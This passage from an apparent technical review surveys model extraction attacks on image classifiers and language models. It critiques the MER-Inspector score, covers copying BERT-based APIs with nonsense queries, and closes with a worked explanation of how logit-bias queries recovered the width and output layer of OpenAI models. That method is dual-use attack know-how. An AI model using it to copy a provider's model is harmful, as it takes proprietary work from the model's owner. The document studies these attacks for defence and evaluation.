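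With artificial pictures as queries, the order reversed. SimpleNet, the least accurate target, became the easiest to copy for both ResNet substitutes, and the pre-trained ResNet-34 became the hardest for all three substitutes. The researchers were surprised that SimpleNet's labels were the most useful, because it was also the least accurate on the artificial pictures themselves. The advantage of attacking an accurate target evidently depends on suitable queries.

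Unlike their fidelity, the task accuracy of the ResNet-34 copies was practically the same for all three targets after 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, at 96.29%, 96.67% and 96.49%. In SECURITYNET, by contrast, copies of more accurate CIFAR-10 targets tended to be less accurate. Those targets returned probabilities, so the new result is consistent with the suspicion that the probabilities, not the labels, caused the decline. However, three targets with accuracies between 92% and 97% aren't enough to confirm this.

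These results can't establish a general rule about architecture, because neither architecture is a transformer and all the targets learned the same task. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber suggest paying less attention to the complexity of the target and more to the complexity of its task, but their experiment used only one task, so it can't test this. The paper also gives a single figure for each configuration, so it is unclear how much retraining the models would change the smaller differences.

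According to the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, *Holistic Implicit Factor Evaluation of Model Extraction Attacks* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2023) trained 16 target architectures on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, for a total of 64 targets. This design can show whether an architecture that is hard to copy on one task is also hard to copy on another.

Differences between targets may also partly reflect how well each substitute happened to train, because some copies fell far short of what the same kind of answers allows. In the CIFAR-10 results that Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber cite for comparison, Yan and colleagues' target was 90.45% accurate, and 8,000 hard labels on original data gave a copy with 59.90% fidelity. With unrelated images, fidelity was 32.20%. The SimpleNet copy of SimpleNet, which had no pre-training, reached 73.01% with only 5,000 queries.

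### Pre-training on both sides

The pre-trained ResNet-18 substitute had a larger advantage over the SimpleNet substitute when queries were scarce. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, SimpleNet reached 48% to 51% fidelity and ResNet-18 reached 81% to 83%. With 45,000 images, the gap shrank to 1.1 points when the target was SimpleNet and 5.1 points when it was the pre-trained ResNet-34. However, the only substitute without pre-training was also the smallest and had a different architecture. Training the same ResNet-18 with and without pre-training would have isolated the effect.

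Pre-training also made an attack without real images appear to need unusually few queries. With 10,000 artificial images, a pre-trained ResNet-18 copied the scratch-trained ResNet-34 with 73.40% fidelity, while SimpleNet reached 43.49%. The low query count therefore depended on the substitute's pre-training as well as the generator's.

Training a target from scratch gives its owner little protection. In this test, a pre-trained ResNet-34 matched the scratch-trained SimpleNet's predictions about as often as those predictions were correct. Atli and colleagues, by contrast, had found their two scratch-trained targets much harder to copy with pre-trained substitutes.

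The SimpleNet substitute learned better from the targets that had also started from random weights. The gap was largest with artificial pictures, where after 45,000 queries the substitute reached 68.34% fidelity to the scratch-trained ResNet-34 and 51.01% to the pre-trained one. Both targets have the same architecture, so that can't be the cause. A shortage of queries can't explain the gap either, because it grew from 1 point at 1,000 queries to 17 at 45,000. The pre-trained target's labels were also no worse, since they matched the intended class on 96.78% of the artificial validation pictures, compared with 91.40% for the scratch-trained network.

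Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber conclude that a copier should train the substitute the same way the owner trained the target. Matching the training can only be part of the explanation, because the pre-trained substitutes also did worse against the pre-trained target when they were trained on artificial pictures, by 3.3 points for ResNet-18 and 1.1 for ResNet-34. Labels that nearly always match the intended class may reveal little about how the target separates real photographs, but nobody tested this.

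Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, also reported that substitutes without pre-trained weights were much worse. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber point out that the images used for pre-training overlapped with the target's training data, so the substitute had already learned part of the task.

Results on commercial services were more mixed. In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) copied services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese company Face++ that recognised facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. For facial expressions, pre-training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet or on a face dataset helped only slightly. For text, pre-training raised the fidelity of an XLNet language model to Amazon's service from 36.39% to 84.50%, and to Microsoft's from 65.78% to 86.19%.

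### Fitting the substitute to the data

Many earlier researchers advised copiers to use a substitute at least as complex as the target. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber recommend one that suits the amount and complexity of the copier's data. The target may be larger than its task requires, and the copier needs to learn only the task as it appears in the labelled queries.

Their results agree at least that the copy doesn't need the same architecture as the target. The best copy of SimpleNet was a ResNet-34. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, ResNet-18 copied all three targets more faithfully than ResNet-34 did, even though two of the targets were ResNet-34s. With 45,000 queries, ResNet-34 was slightly better in every case. The bigger network seems to need a large query set to outperform the smaller one.

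They also estimated how complex the copier's images were, by comparing a substitute's score on held-out images from the copier's own collection with its score on CIFAR-10. A lower score on the copier's images means that those images are harder to classify. These are the fidelities for a ResNet-18 copy of the scratch-trained ResNet-34 after 45,000 queries:

| Copier's images | Fidelity on the copier's own held-out images | Fidelity on CIFAR-10 test images |
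|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 77.88% | 89.64% |
| Artificial | 92.94% | 77.28% |

By this measure, CINIC-10 is harder than CIFAR-10 and the artificial images are easier. CINIC-10 produced the better copy. The researchers conclude that a copier with data from the right problem domain should prefer images at least as complex as the target's training data. But CINIC-10 and the artificial images differ in more than complexity, because CINIC-10 contains photographs and the artificial images came from a generator. A fair test would compare easy and hard photographs from the same source.

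The table also shows that a copier without CIFAR-10 images to test on can badly misjudge an attack. Using the artificial set, the copier would estimate that the copy agreed with the target 93% of the time. Using CINIC-10, the copier would underestimate agreement by about 12 points.

The better choice between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also depended on the data, but less consistently. ResNet-18 was better in most cases with 1,000 or 5,000 artificial pictures, and ResNet-34 was usually better with CINIC-10, though many of these differences were only a point or two. The advice to choose depth based on the data is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that a copier doesn't need the target's architecture.

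Liang and colleagues found even smaller differences between substitutes. They copied the face services with four ResNets of 18 to 101 layers, including a wide version. The fidelities differed by less than 0.6 points on Amazon's service and less than 0.2 on Face++. Among the convolutional networks, only AlexNet was clearly worse. A vision transformer was hard to train on so few images, and even with pre-training it didn't match a ResNet. This supports the idea that PINCH's low scores for transformers came largely from the substitutes.

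### Optimizers and other training settings

Changing the ResNet made almost no difference to these attacks, but changing the *optimizer*, the rule that adjusts a network's weights based on its errors, sometimes made a large one. Liang and colleagues compared SGD (the oldest and simplest), Adam, its variant AdamW, and Lion (then new). Adam and AdamW gave almost identical results.

| Service and task | Substitute | Lion | AdamW | SGD |
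|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, faces | ResNet-50 | 62.89% | 64.15% | 56.06% |
| Microsoft, faces | ResNet-50 | 84.64% | 84.35% | 81.01% |
| Amazon, text | RoBERTa | 81.20% | 74.72% | 42.93% |
| Microsoft, text | RoBERTa | 86.55% | 85.20% | 65.75% |

In the third row, the target, the queries and the substitute's architecture stayed the same, but fidelity still varied by 38 points. The learning rates may have caused much of this variation. Liang and colleagues gave each optimizer one fixed learning rate per task, taken from an earlier paper, so SGD may have done badly only because its rate was unsuitable.

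Zhang, Fang and Shi had found the reverse: Adam always produced a significantly worse substitute than SGD. In their attack, the set of queries kept changing during training, which was long and reduced the learning rate little. Together, the two results suggest that no optimizer is best for extraction in general. In *From Model Parameters to Data Quality*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined these settings more systematically. They tested five learning rates and eight optimizers, and also varied the batch size and the amount of faulty data. They report that susceptibility to extraction varied widely.

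More elaborate attack methods gave less consistent gains. One that Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber tested, active learning, selects images near the substitute's current decision boundary and avoids ones similar to those already used. With 10,000 artificial images, it raised ResNet-18's fidelity to the three targets by 3 to 5 points. With 1,000, it raised fidelity for two targets and lowered it for the third, perhaps because the early substitute was too inaccurate for selecting useful images. Liang and colleagues saw similar failures when they attacked commercial services with few queries.

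Liang and colleagues also tried MixMatch, which had worked well on CIFAR-10 with very few queries. With 256 queries, it raised fidelity to Amazon's face service from 41.41% to 49.73% on one dataset, and to Microsoft's from 68.94% to 70.25% on another.

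## Predicting which of two architectures is easier to copy

A company choosing between two architectures might want to know which is easier to copy before releasing either. Attacking both networks to find out takes time, and a better attack might later change the answer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed *MER-Inspector* to compare the two from the target models alone. It combines a target's accuracy with a new score for how complicated the target's behaviour is.

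They tested it on 16 architectures from four families: ResNets with 20, 32 and 44 layers, six WideResNets of different depths and widths, DenseNets with 121, 169 and 201 layers, and four sizes of LeViT, a vision transformer designed for speed. They trained each architecture on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST, STL-10 and CelebA, which gave 80 targets.

The copier had nearly every possible advantage. It queried the target with all the target's training images, received probabilities, and trained a substitute with the same architecture and settings for 100 passes. The researchers recorded the substitute's highest fidelity on test images during training.

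### The neural tangent kernel

The new score comes from a theory that treats a neural network as a linear model. For a network with a single output, let g(x) be a list with one number per weight: the rate at which the output for input x changes as that weight changes. If training changes the weights by a small amount D, the output for x changes by about g(x)·D.

The *neural tangent kernel* uses these lists to compare two inputs:

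k(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

If the neural tangent kernel has a large value for two inputs, a training step on one also changes the network's output for the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler developed the theory for very wide networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Large Depth Limit* (2019), they proved that as the layers of a fully connected network become wider without limit, the kernel approaches a fixed one that depends only on the number of layers. Real networks have limited width, and their kernels change during training.

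With N images, the kernel values form a square table, the matrix Θ. A network with K classes has K outputs per image, so Θ has NK rows and NK columns, or 500,000 of each for CIFAR-10. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call their score *Model Recovery Complexity*:

R = Δᵀ Θ⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the list of changes in the target's NK outputs between the start and end of training, Δᵀ is the same list written as a row, and Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of Θ.

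For example, suppose a network has three weights and one output, and the copier sends two images with g = (1, 1, 0) and g = (0, 1, 1). The kernel is 2 between each image and itself and 1 between the two images. If training changed the two outputs by a and b, the score is R = (2a² − 2ab + 2b²)/3.

### A bound on disagreement

Zhang, Hu and colleagues derive the score from an upper bound on the *fidelity gap* G, the probability that substitute and target disagree on a new input:

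G ≤ (1/N) Σ 1[mᵢ ≤ γ] + (4KR/(γN)) √Tr(Θ) + 3 √(log(2M/δ)/(2N))

The remaining symbols are:

- mᵢ is the substitute's output for the target's chosen class on image i, minus its highest output for any other class.
- γ is a positive threshold that the person using the bound chooses.
- Tr(Θ) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of Θ.
- δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.
- M is γ√N/(4K√κ), rounded up, where κ is the largest value the kernel can have between an input and itself.

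The first term is the share of queries on which the substitute doesn't clearly favour the target's class. The second grows with R, so a higher score allows more disagreement. The third shrinks as the number of images grows. Because this is only an upper bound, a high score doesn't prove the copy will be poor.

### Size, not distance

The paper also gives an intuitive explanation of the score R, but the explanation is wrong. In the linear theory, a copier can learn only the part of the target's weight change D that can be built from the queried images' lists g(x). This part is PD, where P is a projection. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe R as the "distance" between PD and D, so a small score would mean a close copy.

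However, their own formula is R = DᵀPD. Projecting something twice has the same effect as projecting it once, so this equals |PD|², the squared length of the part the copier learns. By Pythagoras's theorem,

|D|² = |PD|² + |D − PD|²

If the length of D is fixed, a smaller score therefore means a larger distance. The three-weight network shows the problem:

| Target's weight change D | Output changes | Score R | Part the copier learns | Distance from PD to D |
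|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 3 and 3 | 6 | all of it | 0 |
| (3, 0, −3) | 3 and −3 | 18 | all of it | 0 |
| (3, −3, 3) | 0 and 0 | 0 | nothing | 5.2 |

Of the three targets, the copier fails to learn only the one with the lowest score. It copies the other two perfectly, even though one scores three times as high as the other.

The distance would be zero for every target in the setting the theory describes. The theory assumes that the copier has the target's training images and starting weights. If the network were linear, gradient descent would build D entirely from those images' lists, so the copier could recover all of D. Real copies fall short because real networks aren't linear and training involves randomness.

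The score is easier to understand as a measure of simplicity. R is the squared length of the smallest weight change that would reproduce the target's output changes on the chosen images. In the example, raising both outputs by 3 takes a smaller change than raising one and lowering the other, because the two images share a weight. Mathematicians call √R the *norm* of the learned function, and a small norm usually means a smooth function. If the target's function is simple in this sense, a substitute that matches it on the queries is less likely to differ from it on other inputs. R also depends on what the target learned, unlike the VC dimension, which is the same for every target in a class.

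Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023) had already used this reading in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*. They studied distillation, which trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They note that Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, had based a bound on nearly the same expression.

### Gaps between the bound and the score

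The bound in Harutyunyan and colleagues' paper has R + 1 where the one in *MER-Inspector* has R. The proof needs an upper limit on the norm, √R, which is larger than R whenever R is below 1. All 80 published scores are below 0.14. On CIFAR-10, for example, the score is 0.00353 for the 20-layer ResNet and 0.00736 for the 44-layer one, so R roughly doubles but R + 1 rises by less than half a percent. The published scores use only a few images, and the full training set would give larger ones. At the published values, though, the theory gives little reason to expect R to rank targets well, so support for the score has to come from the experiments.

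R also depends on the scale of the weights. If a programmer stores every weight at a tenth of its value and multiplies it by ten inside the network, the network computes the same function, but its output is ten times as sensitive to each stored weight. Every entry of Θ is then 100 times as large, and R is 100 times smaller. Harutyunyan and colleagues use an adjusted measure that multiplies R by Tr(Θ), which cancels this effect. The score in *MER-Inspector* leaves out the trace, which may make it unreliable for comparing families whose weights have different scales.

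The choice of kernel is another limitation. Harutyunyan and colleagues use the student's kernel, because what matters is how simple the teacher's outputs are for the student to learn. Zhang, Hu and colleagues use the target's kernel, which is a reasonable substitute only if the copier chooses the same architecture. The same target might be much easier or harder to learn with a different one.

### Calculating the score

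Calculating the whole matrix for CIFAR-10 would take over 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead use 400 training images, half that the target classifies very confidently and half that are hard for it to classify. For CIFAR-100, they use only 40 images, fewer than half the number of classes. With 100 images, the calculation took 269 seconds for a network with nearly 40 million parameters, compared with 2,980 seconds for a simple attack.

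They calculate the kernel after training, when it has largely stopped changing, and use probabilities instead of raw outputs. Because the kernel matrix often has no stable inverse, they raise its eigenvalues (numbers that describe how strongly it stretches different directions) to at least 0.5.

These choices affect how well the score predicts fidelity. For the three ResNets on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was −0.94 with the standard settings. It weakened to −0.32 when the minimum eigenvalue was 5, and became +0.20 when all 400 images came from one end of the confidence range. With 400 random images, the 44-layer ResNet had the lowest score of the three, although it was the hardest to copy. The researchers chose the standard settings partly because they worked well on these same CIFAR-10 targets.

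Using training images may also distort the score, because a network's kernel adapts to their labels. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore measured complexity on 4,096 test images.

### Comparing pairs of targets

To compare two targets, *MER-Inspector* gives their accuracies, their scores and the differences between them to a small neural network, which predicts which target had the more faithful copy. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained this network on 80% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Both targets in a pair had learned the same dataset. The table shows how often the prediction was right, where guessing would give 50%:

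| Pairs | Accuracy only | Score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 53.70% | 88.89% | 79.63% |
| Different families | 89.78% | 55.38% | 93.01% |
| All | 85.00% | 70.42% | 89.58% |

The score worked well within families, and accuracy worked well between families. Combining the score and accuracy improved the overall result by 4.6 points over accuracy alone, but did worse than the score alone within families.

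The averages for CIFAR-10 show why the score failed between families:

| Family | Target accuracy | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.7% | 80.8% | 0.0050 |
| WideResNet | 93.7% | 85.5% | 0.0048 |
| DenseNet | 94.8% | 89.4% | 0.0019 |
| LeViT | 83.1% | 72.7% | 0.0014 |

The score ranks the first three families correctly but not LeViT, which had the lowest score and the least faithful copies. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that the kernel theory can't capture the large differences between transformers and the other networks.

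The LeViT substitutes may also have had too little training. The researchers trained the LeViT targets for 400 passes, twice as long as the others, because they learn slowly, but they trained every substitute, including LeViT's, for 100. As in PINCH, the transformers' low fidelity may therefore be largely due to the substitutes. LeViT appears in 48 of the 93 between-family pairs for each dataset, so this could affect the results a lot. Accuracy may predict fidelity between families partly because LeViT had both the least accurate targets and the least trained substitutes.

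### The effect of depth within a family

As the ordinarily trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 went from 20 to 44 layers, accuracy rose from 90.94% to 92.41%, while fidelity fell from 81.35% to 80.31%. With only one target and one copy per architecture, a difference this small could be chance. Results on the other datasets give some support for a depth effect in ResNets, but not in DenseNets. This table shows the change in fidelity, in percentage points, from the shallowest to the deepest network of each kind. The WideResNets all have twice the standard width.

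| Dataset | ResNet, 20 to 44 layers | WideResNet, 22 to 40 layers | DenseNet, 121 to 201 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.04 | −2.78 | +0.57 |
| STL-10 | −3.99 | −0.91 | +0.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.80 | −0.71 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | −5.67 | −4.07 | +7.20 |
| CelebA | +0.96 | +0.53 | −0.25 |

Deeper ResNets and WideResNets were harder to copy on four of the five datasets, while deeper DenseNets were easier to copy on four of the five. Most of the changes were small, except on CIFAR-100. The substitute always had the same depth as the target, so it isn't clear whether deeper targets are harder to imitate or deeper substitutes are harder to train.

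Some of the distillation experiments by Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the teacher and keeping the student's architecture fixed. On CIFAR-100, they replaced a 56-layer ResNet teacher with a more accurate 110-layer one. Averaged over three runs, student accuracy fell from 68.2% to 67.8% for a 20-layer ResNet and from 50.1% to 48.6% for a widened LeNet-5, a simpler convolutional network. The ResNet student's drop is hardly larger than the variation between runs. They measured accuracy instead of fidelity, but the results also suggest that depth has a small effect.

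How the student used the teacher's outputs mattered much more. Softening the 56-layer teacher's probabilities (making them less extreme) raised the LeNet-5's accuracy from 50.1% to 59.9%. A copier who receives all the probabilities could also soften them. Any score that depends on the target alone will not reflect such effects.

In *MER-Inspector*, width had a more consistent effect than depth. Making a 22-layer WideResNet four times as wide, with about 16 times as many parameters, raised fidelity on all five datasets, by 0.7 to 11.2 points. Lee and colleagues had found that wider targets tended to be harder to copy when the substitute stayed the same. The results may differ because the substitute in *MER-Inspector* became wider too, and wider substitutes generally learn better. Across all 16 architectures on CIFAR-10, the number of parameters correlated only weakly with fidelity (−0.28).

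### How strong the ranking evidence is

The paper reports rank correlations between score and fidelity within each family, but two of the families have only three members. Three networks form three pairs, so the rank correlation can only be −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1. A perfect −1 would occur by chance one time in six.

The 88.89% figure comes from a larger but still small test. The 16 architectures form 27 within-family pairs, or 135 over the five datasets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues included each pair in both orders, making 270, and used about 54 of them for testing, so 88.89% corresponds to 48 correct predictions out of 54. Even if the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 78% to 95%.

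The pairs weren't independent, because each target appears in many of them. The paper also doesn't say whether the researchers kept both orders of a pair together when they split the data. If they split it at random, about four-fifths of the test pairs also appeared in the training data in the opposite order, with the opposite answer. Keeping a whole family or dataset out of training would have been a much stronger test.

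It is possible to avoid this problem by taking the published results for all 80 targets and simply predicting that the target with the lower score has the more faithful copy. The table compares this rule with choosing the more accurate target, counting the three ties in accuracy as wrong:

| Family | Pairs | Correct using score | Correct using accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 15 | 14 | 3 |
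| WideResNet | 75 | 70 | 50 |
| DenseNet | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| LeViT | 30 | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 135 | 114 | 79 |

The score was right for 84% of the pairs, so its success within families doesn't depend on the trained comparison network. But nearly all its advantage over accuracy comes from the ResNets and WideResNets. For DenseNets, the score and accuracy did equally well.

An even simpler rule works almost as well for the ResNets and WideResNets. Choosing the wider network, or the shallower one if the widths are equal, gives the right answer for 78 of the 90 pairs, compared with 84 for the score. This rule was chosen with hindsight, but it suggests that the score adds only a little to what the owner could learn from the network's dimensions. A better argument for the score is that it rose when adversarial training made the three CIFAR-10 ResNets harder to copy without changing their dimensions.

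### Other kinds of attack

*MER-Inspector* is meant to work whatever attack the copier uses. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this by weakening the copier while keeping the comparison network they had already trained. In one attack, the copier sent CIFAR-100 images to CIFAR-10 targets. In another, it received only hard labels, meaning the predicted class without probabilities. In the last two, it could make up to 20,000 queries and chose either images the substitute was uncertain about or a varied set.

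| Attack | Same family: accuracy | Same family: score | Same family: both | All pairs: accuracy | All pairs: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.70% | 88.89% | 79.63% | 85.00% | 89.58% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 55.56% | 75.93% | 72.22% | 88.33% | 90.42% |
| Hard labels | 72.22% | 68.52% | 79.63% | 91.67% | 92.08% |
| 20,000 uncertain images | 64.81% | 72.22% | 72.22% | 91.25% | 91.25% |
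| 20,000 varied images | 57.41% | 72.22% | 72.22% | 90.00% | 91.25% |

The researchers conclude that their measures are still effective. The combined predictions were right for over 90% of all pairs, but adding the score improved on accuracy alone by at most about two points. Within families, the score became much less reliable under every new attack, and with hard labels it did slightly worse than accuracy.

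In all of these tests, the researchers compared targets trained on the same dataset. A high success rate therefore doesn't mean that the score can compare a digit classifier with an animal classifier, or predict how many queries it would take to copy either one.

No one seems to have independently replicated *MER-Inspector* yet, or proposed another method that predicts fidelity without an attack. The measures listed in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), such as fidelity and accuracy per query, describe a copy that already exists. Models with similar accuracy can differ in fairness, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* questions whether a copy with high fidelity behaves like its target, and so whether fidelity is the right thing to predict.

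## What architecture reveals in language models

Nearly all the targets so far have been image classifiers. Copying a text classifier works much the same way, except that almost all modern ones are transformers that start from pre-trained weights. But a model that generates text computes a score for every word it could write next, and a copier who collects enough of these scores can calculate the model's width exactly.

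### Copying BERT with nonsense

BERT is a transformer that turns each word of a text into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Google published its weights, and developers adapt them to a task by adding a small output layer and training the whole network briefly on examples, a step called *fine-tuning*. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tested whether someone with none of the task's data could copy such a model by fine-tuning the same public weights on the model's answers.

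The researchers targeted 24-layer BERT-large models for four tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The copier sent either random words or text from Wikipedia. For tasks that needed a question, they made one by picking random words from the passage and putting a word such as "what" in front, so the questions made no sense even when the passage came from Wikipedia.

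Each pair of numbers in the next table shows the copy's task accuracy, then its fidelity. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of two answers overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Target accuracy | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1%, 92.8% | 91.4%, 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3%, 80.4% | 77.8%, 82.2% |
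| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1, 78.1 | 86.1, 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8%, 72.5% |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | not tested | 72.7%, 84.7% |

Hiding the probabilities did little to protect the target model. When it returned only hard labels, the accuracy of the Wikipedia copies fell by less than one percentage point on SST2, MNLI and BoolQ.

All four targets had the same architecture, so it can't explain why some were easier to copy. The MNLI copier had almost six times as many queries as the SST2 copier and still recovered a smaller share of the target's accuracy. The difficulty of learning MNLI explains only part of this gap. Krishna and colleagues also trained BERT-large on a tenth of each task's real, correctly labelled data. On SST2 it reached 90.4% accuracy, against 89.6% for a copy trained on the same number of Wikipedia queries. On MNLI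 the figures were 81.9% and 68.0%, so the made-up sentence pairs were a much poorer replacement for real data than the Wikipedia sentences were on SST2.

The target's training data also affects how much an attacker can learn from nonsense queries. In a newer version of SQuAD, a third of the questions have no answer in the passage. A BERT-large trained on it classified 97.2% of the random queries as unanswerable, and the copy scored 48.8 overall, compared with 80.4 for its target.

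Answers to nonsense also vary from one training run to another. Five SQuAD targets that differed only in their random seeds agreed at 90.4 F1 on real test questions but only 41.2 on random words. Copies trained on queries where the five agreed were much better than copies trained on the same number of other queries. Even these queries made little sense to people, who gave the targets' exact answer to about 22% of them, compared with 77% of real questions.

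### Matched and mismatched substitutes

BERT also comes in a 12-layer version, BERT-base. Krishna and colleagues tried all four combinations of target and substitute, using Wikipedia queries, and measured task performance:

| Target | Substitute | MNLI accuracy | SQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 24 layers | 77.8% | 86.1 |
| 12 layers | 24 layers | 76.3% | 84.2 |
| 12 layers | 12 layers | 75.7% | 83.0 |
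| 24 layers | 12 layers | 72.5% | 81.2 |

The 24-layer substitute did better than the 12-layer one against both targets, but each substitute learned more from the target with the same number of layers. An experiment with only one substitute would have suggested that deeper targets are easier to copy if that substitute had 24 layers, and harder if it had 12.

Matching the architectures may help because the target and substitute then start from the same public weights, as in Raj and Varma's experiments with vision transformers. The comparison can't isolate the effect of depth because BERT-large is wider as well as deeper. The comparison also doesn't include fidelity.

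XLNet, a pre-trained transformer from outside the BERT family, copied the BERT-large SQuAD target better than a BERT-large substitute did, scoring 89.2 against 86.1. XLNet also scored 2.2 points higher when both networks learned from real questions and correct answers, so most of its 3.1-point advantage probably came from being a better learner.

The worst substitute was QANet, a small network with 1.3 million parameters and no language pre-training beyond ready-made word vectors. It scored 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real SQuAD questions, almost the same as when trained on the correct answers. With Wikipedia queries, its score fell by over 20 points to 58.9, while BERT-large's fell by only 4.5. Pre-training seems to matter most when the queries are unlike the task, though QANet also differed from BERT in size and design. Krishna and colleagues concluded that copiers should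 choose the most powerful pre-trained model available and treat matching the target's architecture as secondary.

### How scores reveal a model's width

A generative language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each prompt, its layers produce a *hidden vector* g of h numbers, where h is the model's width. The output layer is a matrix W with one row of h weights per token, and it turns the hidden vector into one logit per token:

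z = Wg

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each prompt gives 32,000 logits that are all determined by only 4,096 numbers.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this mismatch to measure the width of commercial models. A model with five tokens and h = 2 shows how. The copier sends four prompts and sees only these logits:

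| Prompt | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 10 |

The first two rows aren't multiples of each other, so the width must be at least 2. The third row is the second minus the first, and the fourth is the sum of the first two. Every later row will also be a combination of the first two, however many prompts the copier sends. The number of independent rows, called the *rank*, stays at 2, which is the model's width.

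The columns reveal the output layer. In every row, C = A + B, D = 2A − B and E = A + 2B, so the copier can write the layer's five rows of weights as (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 2). The real weights may differ, because a model with weights half as large and hidden vectors twice as long would return the same logits. In general, the copier recovers W only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix.

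For n prompts, the logits form a matrix Q = WH, where H has n columns and h rows, and h is the model's width. The rank of Q can't exceed h, and it equals h if W and H both have rank h. Rounding errors make the rank hard to compute directly, so Carlini and colleagues calculated the *singular values*, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction. These drop sharply after the h-th value, which gives an estimate of the width. On five of six open models, including LLaMA 65B with a width of 8,192, the estimate differed from the true width by at most one. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

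This calculation doesn't depend on the model's depth. The earlier layers determine which hidden vector a prompt produces, but the vector has h numbers whether there are 12 layers or 120, so the rank doesn't reveal how deep the model is. Attacks on ReLU networks start at the input and have to recover every layer in turn, while this attack starts at the output and stops after one layer.

The number of logits a copier needs depends on the model's width, h, and the size of its vocabulary. To find h, the copier needs slightly more than h prompts and the logits of slightly more than h tokens for each, or about h² logits in total. Recovering the whole output layer takes h logits for every token in the vocabulary.

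### What the attack recovered

Commercial services didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's interface gave the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a *logit bias* to chosen tokens, for example to stop a model from using a certain word. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which moved them into the top five beside the model's usual first choice, R. If y is a returned log probability, then for each raised token i

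zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each query therefore gave four logits relative to R's, and repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave a complete row of the matrix.

With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
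| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full output layer only from ada and babbage.

This information about a deployed transformer is exact, but it covers only a small part of the model. In a model shaped like LLaMA 7B, the output layer has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or 131 million, about 2% of the total. A copier who has these weights still can't reproduce the model's answers without the layers that compute the hidden vector.

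In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because faulty outputs can only raise the estimate and widths are traditionally powers of two. The second reason is fairly weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. They inferred from the width that the model has about 7 billion active parameters, assuming typical proportions.

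They also found that the low rank reduces the number of logits a copier needs from each later prompt. In the five-token example, a copier who knows the relations between the columns can calculate the other three logits from A and B. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the reduction is a factor of about 24. The set of possible outputs is also specific to each model, so customers can use it to check which model a service is running or whether the provider has changed it.

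### Closing the route

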